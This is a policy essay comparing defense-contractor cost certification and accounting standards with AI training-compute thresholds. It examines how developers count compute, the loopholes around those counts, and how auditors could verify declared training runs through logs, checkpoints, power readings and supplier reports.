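Inflation makes a fixed dollar threshold stricter over time, because ordinary purchases grow past it. That is a fair reason to raise it occasionally, but Congress has raised TINA's threshold by much more than inflation. Consumer prices have risen roughly elevenfold since 1962, while the threshold has risen a hundredfold, from $100,000 to $10 million. In real terms, it now exempts contracts about nine times as large as the original law did.

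Better algorithms let developers train capable models without reaching a compute threshold. If the compute needed for the same ability halves each year, a model that needed 10^26 FLOP will need only 1.25 × 10^25 three years later. A threshold of 10^26 will then miss models as capable as those it was meant to catch. If Jared Kaplan's figures for Anthropic are right, most of the Claude models released in 2026 already fall below 10^26. Lowering the threshold every year would keep up with the algorithms, but it would also cover more small developers and harmless models.

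Regulators could make either threshold harder to avoid by adding up a company's activity. TransDigm's Pentagon contracts averaged about $227 million a year, so a rule based on each seller's yearly sales would have covered the company however small its orders were. Feinberg's September memo does the opposite, attaching oversight to contracts rather than companies. For AI, a law could count all the compute a developer uses in a year as well as the compute in each training run. Developers would then gain little by trimming one run, although the rule would still miss a small company that had found a way to train a dangerous model with much less compute.

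## What is counted when a developer states its compute or its cost?

A threshold such as 10^26 FLOP applies equally to all developers only if they count the same things. Two companies could train identical models and honestly report totals on opposite sides of it because one included its failed training runs and the other didn't. Defense contractors once had similar freedom in how they counted costs. From 1962 many had to certify that their data were accurate, but until the 1970s they could largely choose how to divide a factory's overhead among its products.

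### How contractors came to count costs consistently

A supplier's quote is a fact that an auditor can look up. Overhead, such as rent and managers' salaries, is harder to check, because the amount that belongs to one contract depends on how the company divides the total.

Imagine a factory with $10 million of overhead that makes missiles under one government contract and radars under another. The missiles take 60 percent of the labor hours but only 30 percent of the machine hours. If the company divides its overhead by labor hours, the missile contract bears $6 million. If it divides by machine hours, the missile contract bears $3 million. Neither figure is false. The company could even use labor hours for the missiles and machine hours for the radars, and charge the government $13 million for $10 million of overhead:

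(60% × $10 million) + (70% × $10 million) = $13 million

Vice Admiral Hyman Rickover, who ran the Navy's nuclear propulsion program, campaigned for uniform accounting rules. In testimony printed in the Joint Economic Committee's *Economics of Military Procurement* (1968), he described a supplier that charged the government $8 an hour and commercial customers $6 an hour for the same design work. The Pentagon accepted this under generally accepted accounting principles (GAAP), the rules companies use to report to investors. GAO examined the contract at Rickover's request and concluded that the Pentagon had paid $5 million too much.

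The House voted in June 1968 to have GAO write uniform standards, but most witnesses at the Senate hearings objected, and Congress settled for a study of whether such standards were feasible. In *Uniform Cost Accounting Standards in Negotiated Defense Contracts*, a speech he gave as head of GAO, Staats (1968) defined "uniform" as comparable, reliable and consistent in similar circumstances, which is looser than requiring everybody to use one bookkeeping system. GAO's *Feasibility of Applying Uniform Cost-Accounting Standards To Negotiated Defense Contracts* (1970) found that the Pentagon's existing cost principles gave no specific criteria for choosing between accounting methods. It concluded that standards were feasible, but that an exact method for every kind of cost was not.

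Congress created the Cost Accounting Standards Board that August, and the board's 19 standards took effect between 1972 and 1980. GAO's *Cost Accounting Standards* (2020) explains that one standard requires a contractor to estimate costs in its proposals the same way it later records them. Another requires it to allocate each type of cost only once and on only one basis. The factory in the example could no longer switch between labor hours and machine hours to collect the extra $3 million. The second standard also forbids charging a cost directly to a contract and then again as part of overhead, which auditors had caught some contractors doing.

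The largest contractors must also file a disclosure statement, a written description of their accounting practices. A contract clause in the Code of Federal Regulations' *Cost Accounting Standards* requires the statement to explain how the company separates direct costs from indirect ones and how it allocates the latter. A direct cost, such as the price of a missile part, belongs to one contract, while an indirect cost, such as rent, is shared by several. DCAA checks whether the statement is current, accurate and complete, and later whether the company has followed it. If the company hasn't, the government can adjust its contracts and charge interest.

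A disclosure statement makes a certificate more useful because an auditor can compare each figure with a method the company described in advance. The July 2026 cuts that Smith describes left the two standards on consistency unchanged.

GAO did find evidence that such rules deter companies. Most of the 12 companies it interviewed in 2017 that had not worked for the Pentagon blamed expensive contract terms, such as the need for a separate accounting system.

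### OpenAI's revenue: $70 billion or $50 billion

Companies that follow the same accounting principles can still report very different numbers. In September 2026, news outlets widely reported that OpenAI's annualized revenue, its recent sales projected over a full year, was $70 billion. *OpenAI annualized revenue $20 billion less than previously reported* (Mills, 2026) corrects the figure to $50 billion. The difference comes from sales through partners, such as cloud companies that offer OpenAI's models to their own customers.

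If a customer pays a cloud company $100 for an AI service and the cloud company keeps $20, the developer can record $100 of revenue and $20 of expenses, or just $80 of revenue. Its profit is the same either way. Anthropic uses the first method, and OpenAI uses the second for some of its partner sales. OpenAI's investors wanted a figure they could compare with Anthropic's, so the company recalculated its revenue by Anthropic's method and got $70 billion.

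Both methods comply with GAAP. The choice depends on which company controls the customer relationship and is responsible for delivering the product. Francine McKenna, an accounting professor, told Axios that two companies with the same business model can "come to a different conclusion" (*Anthropic and OpenAI's revenue chasm, explained*, 2026).

An outsider can't use one company's ratio to convert the other's revenue figure. A source familiar with Anthropic's finances told Axios that OpenAI's method would lower Anthropic's revenue by 6 to 10 percent. The same change lowers OpenAI's figure by 29 percent, from $70 billion to $50 billion. A reader who took 10 percent off the $70 billion would get $63 billion, which is $13 billion too high. To convert the figures correctly, the reader would need to know how much each company sells through partners and how much the partners keep.

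OpenAI could have truthfully certified either number, as long as it named the method. The problem began when the $70 billion figure circulated without any mention of the method.

### Two formulas for training compute

Compute seems less open to interpretation than revenue, because an operation is an operation. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the scope of the obligations for general-purpose AI models* (2025) describe two ways to estimate it. The first starts from the model:

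C ≈ 6 × P × D

Here C is the training compute in FLOP, P is the number of parameters (the internal numbers that training adjusts), and D is the number of training tokens, which are words or pieces of words. The 6 is the approximate number of operations a chip performs for each parameter on each token. About two of these, a multiplication and an addition, are used to make a prediction, and about four are used to work out how to adjust the parameter.

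The second formula starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

N is the number of chips, L is the number of seconds they ran, and H is the peak speed of one chip. U is the utilization, the average fraction of that peak the chips reached. Chips never reach their peak, partly because they spend time waiting for data from memory or from each other.

DeepSeek-AI's *DeepSeek-V3 Technical Report* (2024) contains enough detail to try both. DeepSeek, a Chinese AI company, trained this model on 14.8 trillion tokens. The model has 671 billion parameters, but it is a mixture of experts, a design that uses only some of the parameters for each token, in this case 37 billion. The first formula gives:

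6 × (37 × 10^9) × (14.8 × 10^12) = 3.3 × 10^24 FLOP

That is a third of the EU's 10^25 threshold. Someone who mistakenly used all 671 billion parameters would get 6 × 10^25, six times the threshold.

The main stage of training took 2.664 million chip-hours on Nvidia H800s, a version of the H100 made for the Chinese market. Both chips have a peak of about 989 trillion operations a second with 16-bit numbers. At full speed they would have performed:

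2.664 million × 3,600 × (989 × 10^12) = 9.5 × 10^24 FLOP

Dividing 3.3 by 9.5 gives a utilization of about 35 percent.

The formulas agree here only because the utilization in the second comes from the first. An outsider who knew only the chip-hours would have to guess the utilization. A guess of 50 percent, which the Commission uses in its own examples, would give 4.7 × 10^24, more than 40 percent too high.

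The number format can cause a larger error. DeepSeek did much of the work with 8-bit numbers, which these chips process about twice as fast. Utilization was only about 17 percent when measured against that higher peak, so multiplying the 8-bit peak by the 35 percent figure would double the total. The correct total doesn't depend on the format, because the Commission counts every operation equally.

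### What DeepSeek's $5.6 million left out

DeepSeek also put a price on the training, by assuming that an H800 rents for $2 an hour:

| Stage | Chip-hours | Cost at $2 an hour |
|---|---|---|
| Main training | 2,664,000 | $5.328 million |
| Training to handle longer texts | 119,000 | $0.238 million |
| Later training as an assistant | 5,000 | $0.010 million |
| Total | 2,788,000 | $5.576 million |

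The total is an estimate of what renting the chips would have cost, not an amount DeepSeek paid. At $3 per chip-hour, it would be $8.4 million.

DeepSeek stated that the figure covered only the "official training" and excluded earlier research and test runs. The figure is chip-hours multiplied by a price, so it also leaves out salaries and the cost of collecting data. Nor does it include the training of DeepSeek-R1, a reasoning model whose methods DeepSeek transferred to V3 during the last stage. This helps explain why the last stage appears to cost only $10,000.

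Readers soon dropped these qualifications. The survey *Challenges and Applications of Large Language Models* (2025) compares "$5–6M" for DeepSeek with about $100 million for OpenAI's GPT-4o and concludes that DeepSeek is cost-efficient. It also attaches the figure to a version of V3 released in March 2025, three months after DeepSeek published its report. DeepSeek may well have been more efficient, but a ratio of 18 to one shows this only if both figures cover the same kinds of work. If the $100 million included experiments, much of the gap could come from differences in what was counted.

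Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025), in *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, call DeepSeek's figure misleadingly low because it omits the cost of R1. They are right that it understates what the model took to develop. But they describe it as a claim about development costs, when DeepSeek had called it a training cost and listed the main exclusions. They also infer that the true cost was "much greater" without a figure for R1, which DeepSeek had not published.

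### Seven principles for counting

Casper and colleagues want standards that developers cannot easily game. They propose seven principles:

- Count all the compute and technical costs that go into developing a model, including teacher models and discarded versions.
- Leave out the cost of open models and data that the developer got free from others.
- Leave out work done only to reduce risks to society, such as training a model to refuse criminal requests.
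- Accept reasonable estimates where exact figures are impractical.
- Require an itemized report that an auditor can check, with reasons for each estimate and exemption.
- Set separate thresholds for cost and for compute.
- Update the thresholds and the counting rules regularly, perhaps every three or six months.

Developers can pay people to write text, which is expensive but uses no compute, or generate it with a model, which is cheap but uses a lot of compute. A developer could therefore stay under a compute threshold by buying more human writing, or under a cost threshold by generating more text. Having separate thresholds for compute and cost makes this harder, because avoiding one would push the developer toward the other.

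The exemption for safety work is sensible because developers might otherwise skip a safety test to stay under a threshold. It is also the easiest principle to abuse. Training that makes a model follow instructions more reliably may make it both safer and more useful, and the developer would be tempted to classify all of it as safety work. Casper and colleagues would require a written justification that an auditor can examine.

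Their first principle is the most demanding. They admit that it leaves a gray area for basic research, which may benefit several models. Contractors face the same question with research that serves many contracts, and one of the 19 accounting standards covers how to allocate those costs. AI developers could allocate compute in a similar way. If a company used 3 × 10^25 FLOP on experiments that helped it train two models, one using 8 × 10^25 FLOP and the other 2 × 10^25, it could divide the experiments between them in the same four-to-one ratio. The larger model would then count as 10.4 × 10^25 FLOP, just over a threshold of 10^26, and the smaller as 2.6 × 10^25.

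Counting the experiments done before training would be a good way to report cost, since somebody paid for them. It makes less sense for a threshold meant to identify powerful models, because a company that experiments a lot doesn't necessarily end up with a more capable model than one that gets the design right the first time.

### The European Commission's rules

The EU's AI Act presumes that a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training compute exceeds 10^25 FLOP, and it gives the developer of such a model extra duties. The European Commission's 2025 guidelines explain which compute counts toward the threshold. The guidelines are not binding, and only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what the Act means, but the Commission intends to base its enforcement on them.

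A developer must generally count all compute that contributes to the model's abilities, including the main training, later training, and generating any synthetic data (text or other material that a model generates) that the developer keeps private. If it builds on or merges existing models, it must add the compute that went into those. It can leave out tests, exploratory research, and training for a separate "teacher" or scoring model.

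The difference from Casper and colleagues' approach can be large. Here is how each would count the work behind one invented model, in units of 10^24 FLOP:

| Work | Compute | European Commission | Casper and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final training run | 6 | 6 | 6 |
| Abandoned training run | 2 | 0 | 2 |
| Private synthetic data | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Reinforcement learning | 1.5 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
| Training a scoring model | 0.5 | 0 | 0.5 |
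| Training a teacher model | 9 | 0 | 9 |
| Tests for dangerous abilities | 0.5 | 0 | 0 |
| Total | 20.5 | 8.5 | 20 |

The same model is below the EU's threshold by the Commission's count but at twice the threshold by the other count. A developer that counted only the final run would report 6.

The Commission also lets developers estimate, provided they believe the true figure is within 30 percent of the one they report. A developer that reported 8.5 × 10^24 could therefore have used as much as 11 × 10^24, which is over the threshold, and still be within the margin. The same is possible for any report above about 7.7 × 10^24. The developer must use its best judgment and document its assumptions, so it may not deliberately pick the low end of the range, but proving that it did so would be difficult. Estimates made before training ends need some margin, but once the run is over, the developer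 has its own logs and should be able to do better than 30 percent.

### Failed runs

The Commission excludes work that improves a model only through lessons people learn from it. Abandoned training runs seem to fit that description, although the guidelines do not mention them. If engineers resume training from an earlier saved copy of the model, the work up to that copy still counts because it is part of the final model.

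Casper and colleagues object that developers often train several versions and release the best. If a developer trained five versions at 6 × 10^24 FLOP each, the Commission's approach would probably count only one, while Casper and colleagues would count all five, or 3 × 10^25 FLOP. The smaller number is better for predicting what the model can do, because the best of five similar runs is usually only a little better than a typical one and much worse than a single run with five times the compute. But a company that gave the cost of the released version's run as the cost of the model would omit 80 percent of what it spent on the five runs.

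### Synthetic data and reinforcement learning

Generating data can take more compute than training on it. In the Commission's example, a developer generates 100 samples and trains on the best ten, and must count the compute for all 100. Say each sample has T tokens, and the model that writes them is the same size as the one in training. Writing a token takes about two operations per parameter, and training on it takes about six:

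(2 × P × 100T) + (6 × P × 10T) = 260 × P × T

The standard formula, applied to the ten samples, would give only 60 × P × T, less than a quarter of the total.

When a developer generates 100 synthetic samples to find ten good ones, the compute used to generate all 100 went into producing those ten. Some companies would prefer not to track this compute because most synthetic data never reaches the final training set. That objection is fair for data from abandoned experiments, but the Commission already excludes that data.

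Reinforcement learning works in a similar way. The model attempts a task many times, a scoring system grades the attempts, and training makes the successful approaches more likely. The guidelines do not mention these attempts, but the general rule appears to cover them because the training depends on them. DeepSeek-V3's last training stage took about 0.2 percent of its chip-hours, so in 2024 a developer could ignore the issue with little error. Later stages now use a large share of the compute, so the issue matters far more.

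### Distillation

In distillation, a developer uses a large teacher model to train a smaller student model, which can learn much of the teacher's skill with a fraction of the compute. The Commission counts the compute used to generate private text for the student, but not the compute used to train the teacher. A developer could therefore use 5 × 10^25 FLOP to train a teacher that it never sells, then release a highly capable student with a counted total of 5 × 10^24 FLOP.

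There are two reasons to leave out the teacher's compute. One teacher may have dozens of students, and counting its full compute for each would put even a tiny model for phones over the threshold. A teacher may also have started as an earlier version of the student, so adding the two totals would count the shared training twice. Casper and colleagues would accept the larger totals because they worry more about developers moving work into exempt categories. A regulator could instead require developers to name the teacher and report its compute separately, then look more closely at students that perform unusually well for their size.

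The Commission also exempts synthetic data that anyone can access, because developers can't always tell it apart from other public text. A developer can therefore lower its total by publishing the data its own model wrote. Casper and colleagues suggest closing a similar gap by counting open resources that a developer released shortly before starting work on a new model, for instance within six months.

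### Changing another company's model

A company that adapts someone else's model becomes responsible for it under the AI Act only if its changes use more than a third of the original training compute, according to the European Commission's *General FAQ*. Even then, it has to document only what it changed.

For DeepSeek-V3, the limit of one third of the original compute is about 1.1 × 10^24 FLOP. DeepSeek's last training stage, which turned the raw model into an assistant, used about 0.5% of that. Another company could repeat the entire stage with different goals and no safety training and stay far below the limit.

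A high limit spares the many small businesses that make harmless adjustments, as the Commission wants. But compute is a poor measure of how much a modification matters. Casper and colleagues note that modest further work on a highly capable model can substantially change its capabilities. They leave open how regulators should handle this, and mention a California bill, vetoed in 2024, that had a second threshold for changes to models already covered.

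### A disclosure statement for compute

An itemized report would make the choice of a single correct total less important. If the developer in the table reported all seven lines, an EU official could add three of them to get 8.5 × 10^24, and an official elsewhere could add six to get 20 × 10^24. If the developer reported only one total, an official who needed a different one could not calculate it.

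The developer could also describe its counting method before training starts, much as a contractor files its accounting practices. The description would include the formula, the number format behind the peak speed, the source of the utilization figure, and how the developer treats failed runs, teacher models and shared experiments. The developer would then have to use the same method for every model and every audience, so it could not include experiments when telling investors how much compute it has and leave them out when reporting to a regulator.

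Developers already need records of chip use to run their data centers, so the standard might require less new bookkeeping than contractors faced in the 1970s. It should also follow GAO's 1970 advice and leave some methods open, since a detailed rule for today's training techniques may not fit next year's. But using a consistent method cannot reveal a teacher model that the developer leaves off the list.

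## How can an outsider check a compute figure?

In the December 2026 post that put most of that year's Claude models below 10^26 FLOP, Kaplan also wrote that public estimates have typically been too high. Sam McCandlish, Anthropic's chief architect, added that many of the models took far less than 10^26 FLOP, according to 机器之心's Chinese news report *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026). backslashN notes that McCandlish also clarified that the figure includes reinforcement learning and other later training as well as the first stage.

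The claim is about "most" released models, so it allows for exceptions, and Vladimir Nesov points out in the same LessWrong thread that Anthropic's strongest released models may have used more compute. It also leaves out three models that the company has kept for internal use. Kaplan's charts show that the newest of these, from November, scores well above anything Anthropic sells.

California's SB 53 and New York's RAISE Act both use 10^26 FLOP to define frontier models. Since June 2026, Anthropic has called for a threshold of 10^25 FLOP for large developers. The low compute figure strengthens Anthropic's argument for changing the law. Because Anthropic wants a lower threshold, it is not using the figure to escape the law.

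### Estimates from public facts

Epoch AI's *Estimation* explains how the group fills in the compute figures in its database of AI models. If a developer has published a total, Epoch uses it. Otherwise, Epoch counts operations from the model's size and training data, or estimates from the hardware if it lacks those numbers. It prefers counting operations because the hardware method usually requires a guess at utilization, typically between 30 and 50 percent.

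For an image model called ImageGPT, the developer reported only about 2,500 days of work on one type of chip. Epoch assumed a 16-bit number format, which gives that chip a peak of 125 trillion operations a second, and 30 percent utilization. With 86,400 seconds in a day, the estimate is:

2,500 × 86,400 × (125 × 10^12) × 0.3 = 8.1 × 10^21 FLOP

When a developer reveals almost nothing, Epoch can estimate a model's compute from its test scores. It fits a curve to models whose compute and scores are known, then finds the amount of compute that matches the new model's score. This works best when all the models were trained about equally efficiently. If a company with better methods gets a higher score from the same compute, the curve will overestimate its compute, which is the kind of error Kaplan complains of.

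Kaplan's charts illustrate how misleading scores can be. OpenAI's GPT-4.5 had a lower (better) pretraining loss than its o3 model, but o3 scored 149 on Anthropic's index of general ability and GPT-4.5 only 137. Someone who estimated compute from the scores would probably conclude that o3 took more, but the losses suggest that GPT-4.5 did.

Epoch rates each estimate by how far off it could be, with a 90 percent chance that the true value lies inside the range. Here is what each rating would mean for an estimate of 3 × 10^26 FLOP:

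| Rating | Margin | Range in FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | 3 times | 10^26 to 9 × 10^26 |
| Likely | 10 times | 3 × 10^25 to 3 × 10^27 |
| Speculative | 31 times | 10^25 to 9 × 10^27 |

Epoch rates its estimate for OpenAI's GPT-4 as speculative because it relies on secondhand reports about the hardware and the length of training. It gives its best rating to figures that developers report directly. The ratings therefore account for errors in estimation, but not for the possibility that a developer's report is false.

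Nesov's estimate for the Claude Opus 4 models, which the thread discusses, had a similarly weak basis. Nesov had assumed that the models used 650 billion parameters for each token and trained on 120 tokens per parameter. With the standard formula, that gives:

6 × (650 × 10^9) × (120 × 650 × 10^9) = 3.0 × 10^26 FLOP

After Kaplan's post, Nesov suggested 450 billion parameters and 60 tokens per parameter:

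6 × (450 × 10^9) × (60 × 450 × 10^9) = 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP

Both sets of assumptions are reasonable, but the second total is a quarter of the first. Nesov chose the new values to fit Anthropic's claim, so their agreement with it is not independent evidence for the claim.

The number of parameters each model uses per token and the number of tokens it trained on would largely settle the matter. So would its chip-hours, utilization and number format. Anthropic has all of this information but may not want to publish it. However, Anthropic and OpenAI have promised to admit embedded evaluators, outsiders with access similar to an employee's. These evaluators could read the training records and report only whether each model fell below 10^26. Competitors would learn much less from a yes or no than from the evidence that Anthropic redacted from METR's assessment.

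### Confirming a run and ruling one out

An auditor can read a model's training records to confirm a run that the developer has declared, but can't use them to rule out other runs.

On November 30, 2026, Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would delay pretraining its next frontier model by at least six weeks. Training records can't confirm that no such training is happening, so an auditor would need to know what all of Anthropic's chips, including any it rented, were doing during those weeks.

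### Bills, chips and electricity

Financial records are the easiest to get, and auditors already know how to test them. Auditors can compare these records with the expected cost of a training run. For example, a run of 10^26 FLOP on H100 chips at 40 percent utilization needs about 69 million chip-hours, which would cost about $139 million at $2 an hour, the price DeepSeek assumed.

The nearly $10 billion that You reports for Anthropic's third quarter of 2026 would pay for about 72 such runs, so the total can't show whether a particular Claude model stayed below the threshold. Comparing a total with the price of a run would be more useful for testing a start-up's claim to have done 10^26 FLOP of training on a budget of $10 million.

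Chip purchases also limit how much compute a company can have used, and the manufacturer keeps sales records that the developer cannot alter. But a developer can rent chips that somebody else bought, and some buyers evade the records. Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, reports trade data suggesting that smugglers moved $3 billion of chips to China through Malaysia. If each chip cost $30,000 and matched an H100, that would be 100,000 chips, enough to complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about 29 days.

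Electricity is harder to hide, and the utility that measures it has no stake in the developer's figure. Epoch AI estimates a cluster's power by multiplying the chips' own power by 1.82 for the rest of the server equipment, and by 1.08 for cooling and other losses. For the 25,000 H100s that would need nearly four months to reach 10^26 FLOP, at 700 watts each:

25,000 × 700 × 1.82 × 1.08 = 34 million watts

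If a developer said it had done this run in four months at a site that never drew more than 10 million watts, the meter readings would disprove the claim, because the same chips would need more than a year with so little power. But a steady draw of 34 million watts would not prove that the run took place, since the chips might have been used to answer customers' questions. The auditor also needs to know the type of chip, because newer chips do more work per watt.

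A more serious limitation of totals for money, chips and power is that they only set a maximum for compute. A maximum can expose a company that claims too much, but a developer near a legal threshold is tempted to claim too little, and a falsely low figure will still be below the maximum.

### Cluster logs

To catch an understated figure, an auditor has to find out what the chips did. The software that assigns jobs to a developer's chips can record each job. Dean and Larsen (2026), in *Pacing AI via Compute Reallocation*, propose that every AI company log all its work in one database and publish a summary, perhaps every two weeks, after an outside auditor has checked it.

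For each research job, the log would show who ran it, the type of chip, the chip-hours, the dates, the code, the data and any other jobs it started. For each use of a model, the log would also show the number of tokens and whether the output later went into training. Without that record of later training use, a developer could leave the compute used to generate synthetic data out of a model's total. The developer would convert chip-hours into a common unit, such as H100-hours, and publish the conversion rates.

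To confirm a declared run, an auditor would follow the links between jobs and add up the chip-hours behind the model. The auditor could then compare the result with the compute calculated from the model's size and data. If that calculation gives 7.3 × 10^25 FLOP, the run should have taken about 51 million H100-hours at 40 percent utilization. If the logs show 90 million, then either utilization was only about 23 percent or the developer did training that it left out of the total. Engineers measure utilization during a run, so the auditor can ask for those measurements.

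The developer writes the logs itself, so the auditor must also check that they are complete. Over two weeks, 100,000 chips have 33.6 million chip-hours available. The logged jobs and idle time should add up to that total. If they add up to only 31 million, the developer has to explain the missing 2.6 million. Hourly power readings can show whether chips the developer listed as idle were working.

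A developer could still make the hours add up by labeling a training job as work for customers. Under some contracts, the developer keeps none of the customer's text, so the auditor would have no transcripts to check. Billing records would help, because real customers pay for what they use.

Dean and Larsen regard misclassified work as one of the most worrying loopholes, and do not think basic logging could withstand a determined company. They argue that additional measures could reduce the error to about 6 percent. That would be accurate enough for their purpose of checking that companies have moved a large share of their compute away from making models more capable, but not for a compute threshold. If a developer with the equivalent of a million H100s hid 6 percent of them, those 60,000 chips could complete a run of 10^26 FLOP in about seven weeks.

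Log inspection could begin now because it needs no new hardware, but it does need a developer that will let the auditor see its internal systems. Anthropic already publishes some figures on how it allocates its compute, and plans to have its embedded evaluators monitor them.

### Repeating part of the training

Even complete logs may not show whether a job was labeled correctly. An auditor can test this by repeating some of the work. During a long training run, developers regularly save copies of the model, known as checkpoints, so that they can resume after a failure. The auditor loads one checkpoint, continues training with the recorded data and settings, and sees whether the result matches the next checkpoint.

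Suppose a run has 1,000 stretches between checkpoints and the developer has faked 10 percent of them. If the auditor picks 22 stretches at random, the chance of catching at least one fake is:

1 − 0.9^22 = 90 percent

The auditor would have to repeat only 2.2 percent of the computation. For a run of 10^26 FLOP, that would cost about $3 million at the earlier price.

But a developer that wants to hide compute may need to fake only one stretch. It could train a model in secret, then insert it into the record of a smaller run as if that run had produced it. Twenty-two random checks would have a 2.2 percent chance of finding that stretch. The auditor can do much better by measuring how far the model changed between each checkpoint and the next, and repeating the stretches with the largest changes. The measuring takes little computing. The auditor should also check that the run started from random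 numbers and not from an already trained model.

If the record passes the test, the auditor has good evidence that the declared training produced the model. The test does not reveal abandoned runs or the compute used to produce the training data. For example, a student model's record could be accurate even if a much larger, undisclosed teacher model generated the training text.

This method requires more from the developer than inspecting logs does. The auditor needs the model, the data and the code, which are among a company's most valuable secrets, so the work would probably have to take place on the developer's premises. The developer also has to store the checkpoints. For a model the size of DeepSeek-V3, each one takes at least 1.3 terabytes, so 1,000 of them would take at least 1.3 petabytes.

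Repeating a training run also rarely gives exactly the same numbers. Chips may add numbers in a different order each time and round them slightly differently, and these differences can grow over many steps. The auditor therefore has to accept a near match, which gives a dishonest developer some room to cheat. A cooperative developer could try the method on a small model today. A frontier run would be much harder to check, especially the reinforcement learning, where the model's own attempts become the training data. The auditor would have to generate those attempts again unless the developer had saved them all.

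### Monitoring the network and the chips

Inspectors could also monitor the traffic between chips while a data center is running. A large training run spreads one model over thousands of chips, which have to exchange results constantly. Answering a customer takes a much smaller group of chips. A device that measures the traffic between groups could therefore help inspectors spot large training runs without reading any of the data. Inspectors could also limit the capacity of the connections between groups, which would make a large run impractically slow.

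This kind of monitoring can provide evidence that something is not happening, which a training record cannot do. During Anthropic's six-week delay, monitors at its data centers could have shown whether any large group of chips was behaving as chips do in pretraining. Inspectors would need to know about every site, install the monitors, and confirm that no cable bypassed them.

Reinforcement learning weakens the test because much of its computing goes into generating the model's attempts at a task, which produces traffic a lot like that from serving customers. According to 机器之心, Kaplan warned that a limit that covered only pretraining would push companies toward smaller models with very intensive reinforcement learning. Those runs would be harder for network monitors to detect than the larger pretraining runs they replaced.

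The most intrusive method is to have each chip count its own operations and sign the total with a secret key. Inspectors could then add up the totals without trusting the developer's logs, but the totals wouldn't show what the operations were for. The manufacturer would also have to build in the counter and protect it from an owner who can take the chip apart, and replacing the chips already in use would take years. In the meantime, inspectors could begin testing traffic monitors on existing networks.

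### Finding undeclared runs

Monitors and logs are no use at a data center the auditor doesn't know about. DCAA had the same problem with subcontracts it didn't know about. Dean and Larsen see computing outside the company's own systems as another of the most worrying loopholes in their scheme. A developer could rent chips through an affiliate or have a partner do the training, and its own logs would still show no discrepancy.

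An outsider has a lot of computing to search. According to Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)*, the world's AI chips now have the computing power of about 20 million H100s. It tentatively estimates that OpenAI was using only a little over a tenth of the total at the end of 2025. The 25,000 chips in the four-month example are about 0.1 percent of the world's stock. At 40 percent utilization, all 20 million would perform 10^26 operations in about three and a half hours.

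More efficient training makes the search even harder. Kaplan thinks a developer could stay at the frontier without any single run above 10^26 FLOP, even if it put no limit on the pace of its own research. In the LessWrong thread, backslashN applies this to Plan A, which would make new training methods public and rely on monitoring every cluster large enough to exploit them. A secret project would be easier if smaller clusters were enough. Nesov is less worried, guessing that a powerful Claude model called Fable 5 took 3 × 10^26 FLOP and that methods developed since then are about three times as efficient. On those figures, a secret project would still need about 10^26 FLOP to match it. Whether monitoring large clusters is enough depends on how little compute a dangerous model needs, which nobody has established.

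Auditors have a better chance if they start with suppliers, because a developer's own list of data centers could leave out the one that matters. Cloud companies could report every customer that rents more than, say, 5,000 advanced chips, and chip makers could report large buyers. The auditor would compare these reports with the developer's list. Payments are also more useful here than for checking a declared run. A $139 million bill doesn't stand out in Anthropic's total spending, but an auditor who goes through individual payments should notice one to a data center that is not on the list.

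None of these checks is reliable alone, which is the case for layered verification, or using several at once. Imagine that the logs would expose a hidden run 60 percent of the time, the payments 50 percent and the suppliers' reports 50 percent. If the three are independent, the chance that a run escapes them all is:

0.4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 10 percent

In practice the three checks are not fully independent. A developer could defeat them all by having a foreign affiliate rent unreported chips with the affiliate's own money. Employees may be the best remaining source, because a large run needs many engineers and any of them could report it. Even so, an auditor could not certify that a company has no undeclared runs anywhere. The auditor could say only that there were none above a certain size at the listed sites, and that the payments and suppliers' reports showed no sign of others.

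### What an officer could certify now

Like a TINA certificate, a certificate for compute could be limited to facts. These would be facts that a developer's records already contain, or that it could start recording before its next run:

| What the officer certifies | What an auditor would test |
|---|---|
| Parameters used per token, and tokens processed | Training settings, checkpoints, data records |
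| Chip-hours, chip type and number format | Job logs, cloud invoices, power readings |
| Reinforcement learning and private synthetic data | Linked jobs and token counts |
| The starting model and any teacher models | The earliest checkpoint, records of access to other models |
| All data centers and cloud suppliers used | Contracts, payments, suppliers' own reports |

The certificate would also state the total compute in FLOP and how it was counted. The officer should not have to certify the model's capabilities or how much compute the next model will need.

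An officer can be fairly sure of the first four rows after asking the engineers who trained the model. The last row is harder because an officer at a large company may not know about every contract. TINA's rule on information reasonably available within the company would give officers a reason to search the payment records before signing.

Dean and Larsen also want companies to state outright that they do no such work on outside computers and have not mislabeled any training. Without that statement, a company that left out a rented cluster could claim it had only misunderstood what to list. They suggest first putting the report in the safety framework that SB 53 requires, then moving it to financial filings or another channel with real liability. They expect that a chief executive who feared making a false statement would order more internal checks.

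The certificate also needs a date. Nesov suspects that Anthropic and OpenAI keep training their models between releases. A developer might truthfully certify 9 × 10^25 FLOP in August, then add 2 × 10^25 by November and bring the total over 10^26. Unlike a price negotiation, a model's training has no final date, so a developer would need to file a new certificate whenever further training takes a model past a threshold.

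## Can test results be certified the way costs are?

A developer can certify which tests it ran on a model and what happened in them, but it cannot certify in the same sense that the model is safe, because that is a judgment, like a contractor's forecast of its labor hours. Even a certificate limited to facts needs checking. The Pentagon has relied on contractors' statements about the security of their computer networks and the strength of the steel in submarines, and those statements have sometimes been badly wrong.

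### Contractors that graded their own security

Many defense contractors keep sensitive but unclassified government information on their own computers. The Pentagon requires them to protect it with 110 security measures, such as strong passwords and limits on who can log in. For years, the Pentagon mostly accepted contractors' word that they complied.

The DoD Office of Inspector General's *Audit of Protection of DoD Controlled Unclassified Information on Contractor-Owned Networks* (2019) examined nine contractors' networks and found weaknesses at all of them. The contracting offices had no process for verifying security measures before or after awarding a contract. They didn't always know which contracts involved sensitive information, much as DCAA hadn't known about most subcontracts. The sample was not random and was too small to show how common the weaknesses were. But the inspector general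 found similar failures in a 2022 audit of research contractors. Five had not protected information on removable media, and the inspector general again blamed contracting officers for not checking.

The Pentagon now has contractors report a score for their own security. A company starts with 110 points and loses one, three or five for each measure it has not put in place, so its score can fall as low as −203.

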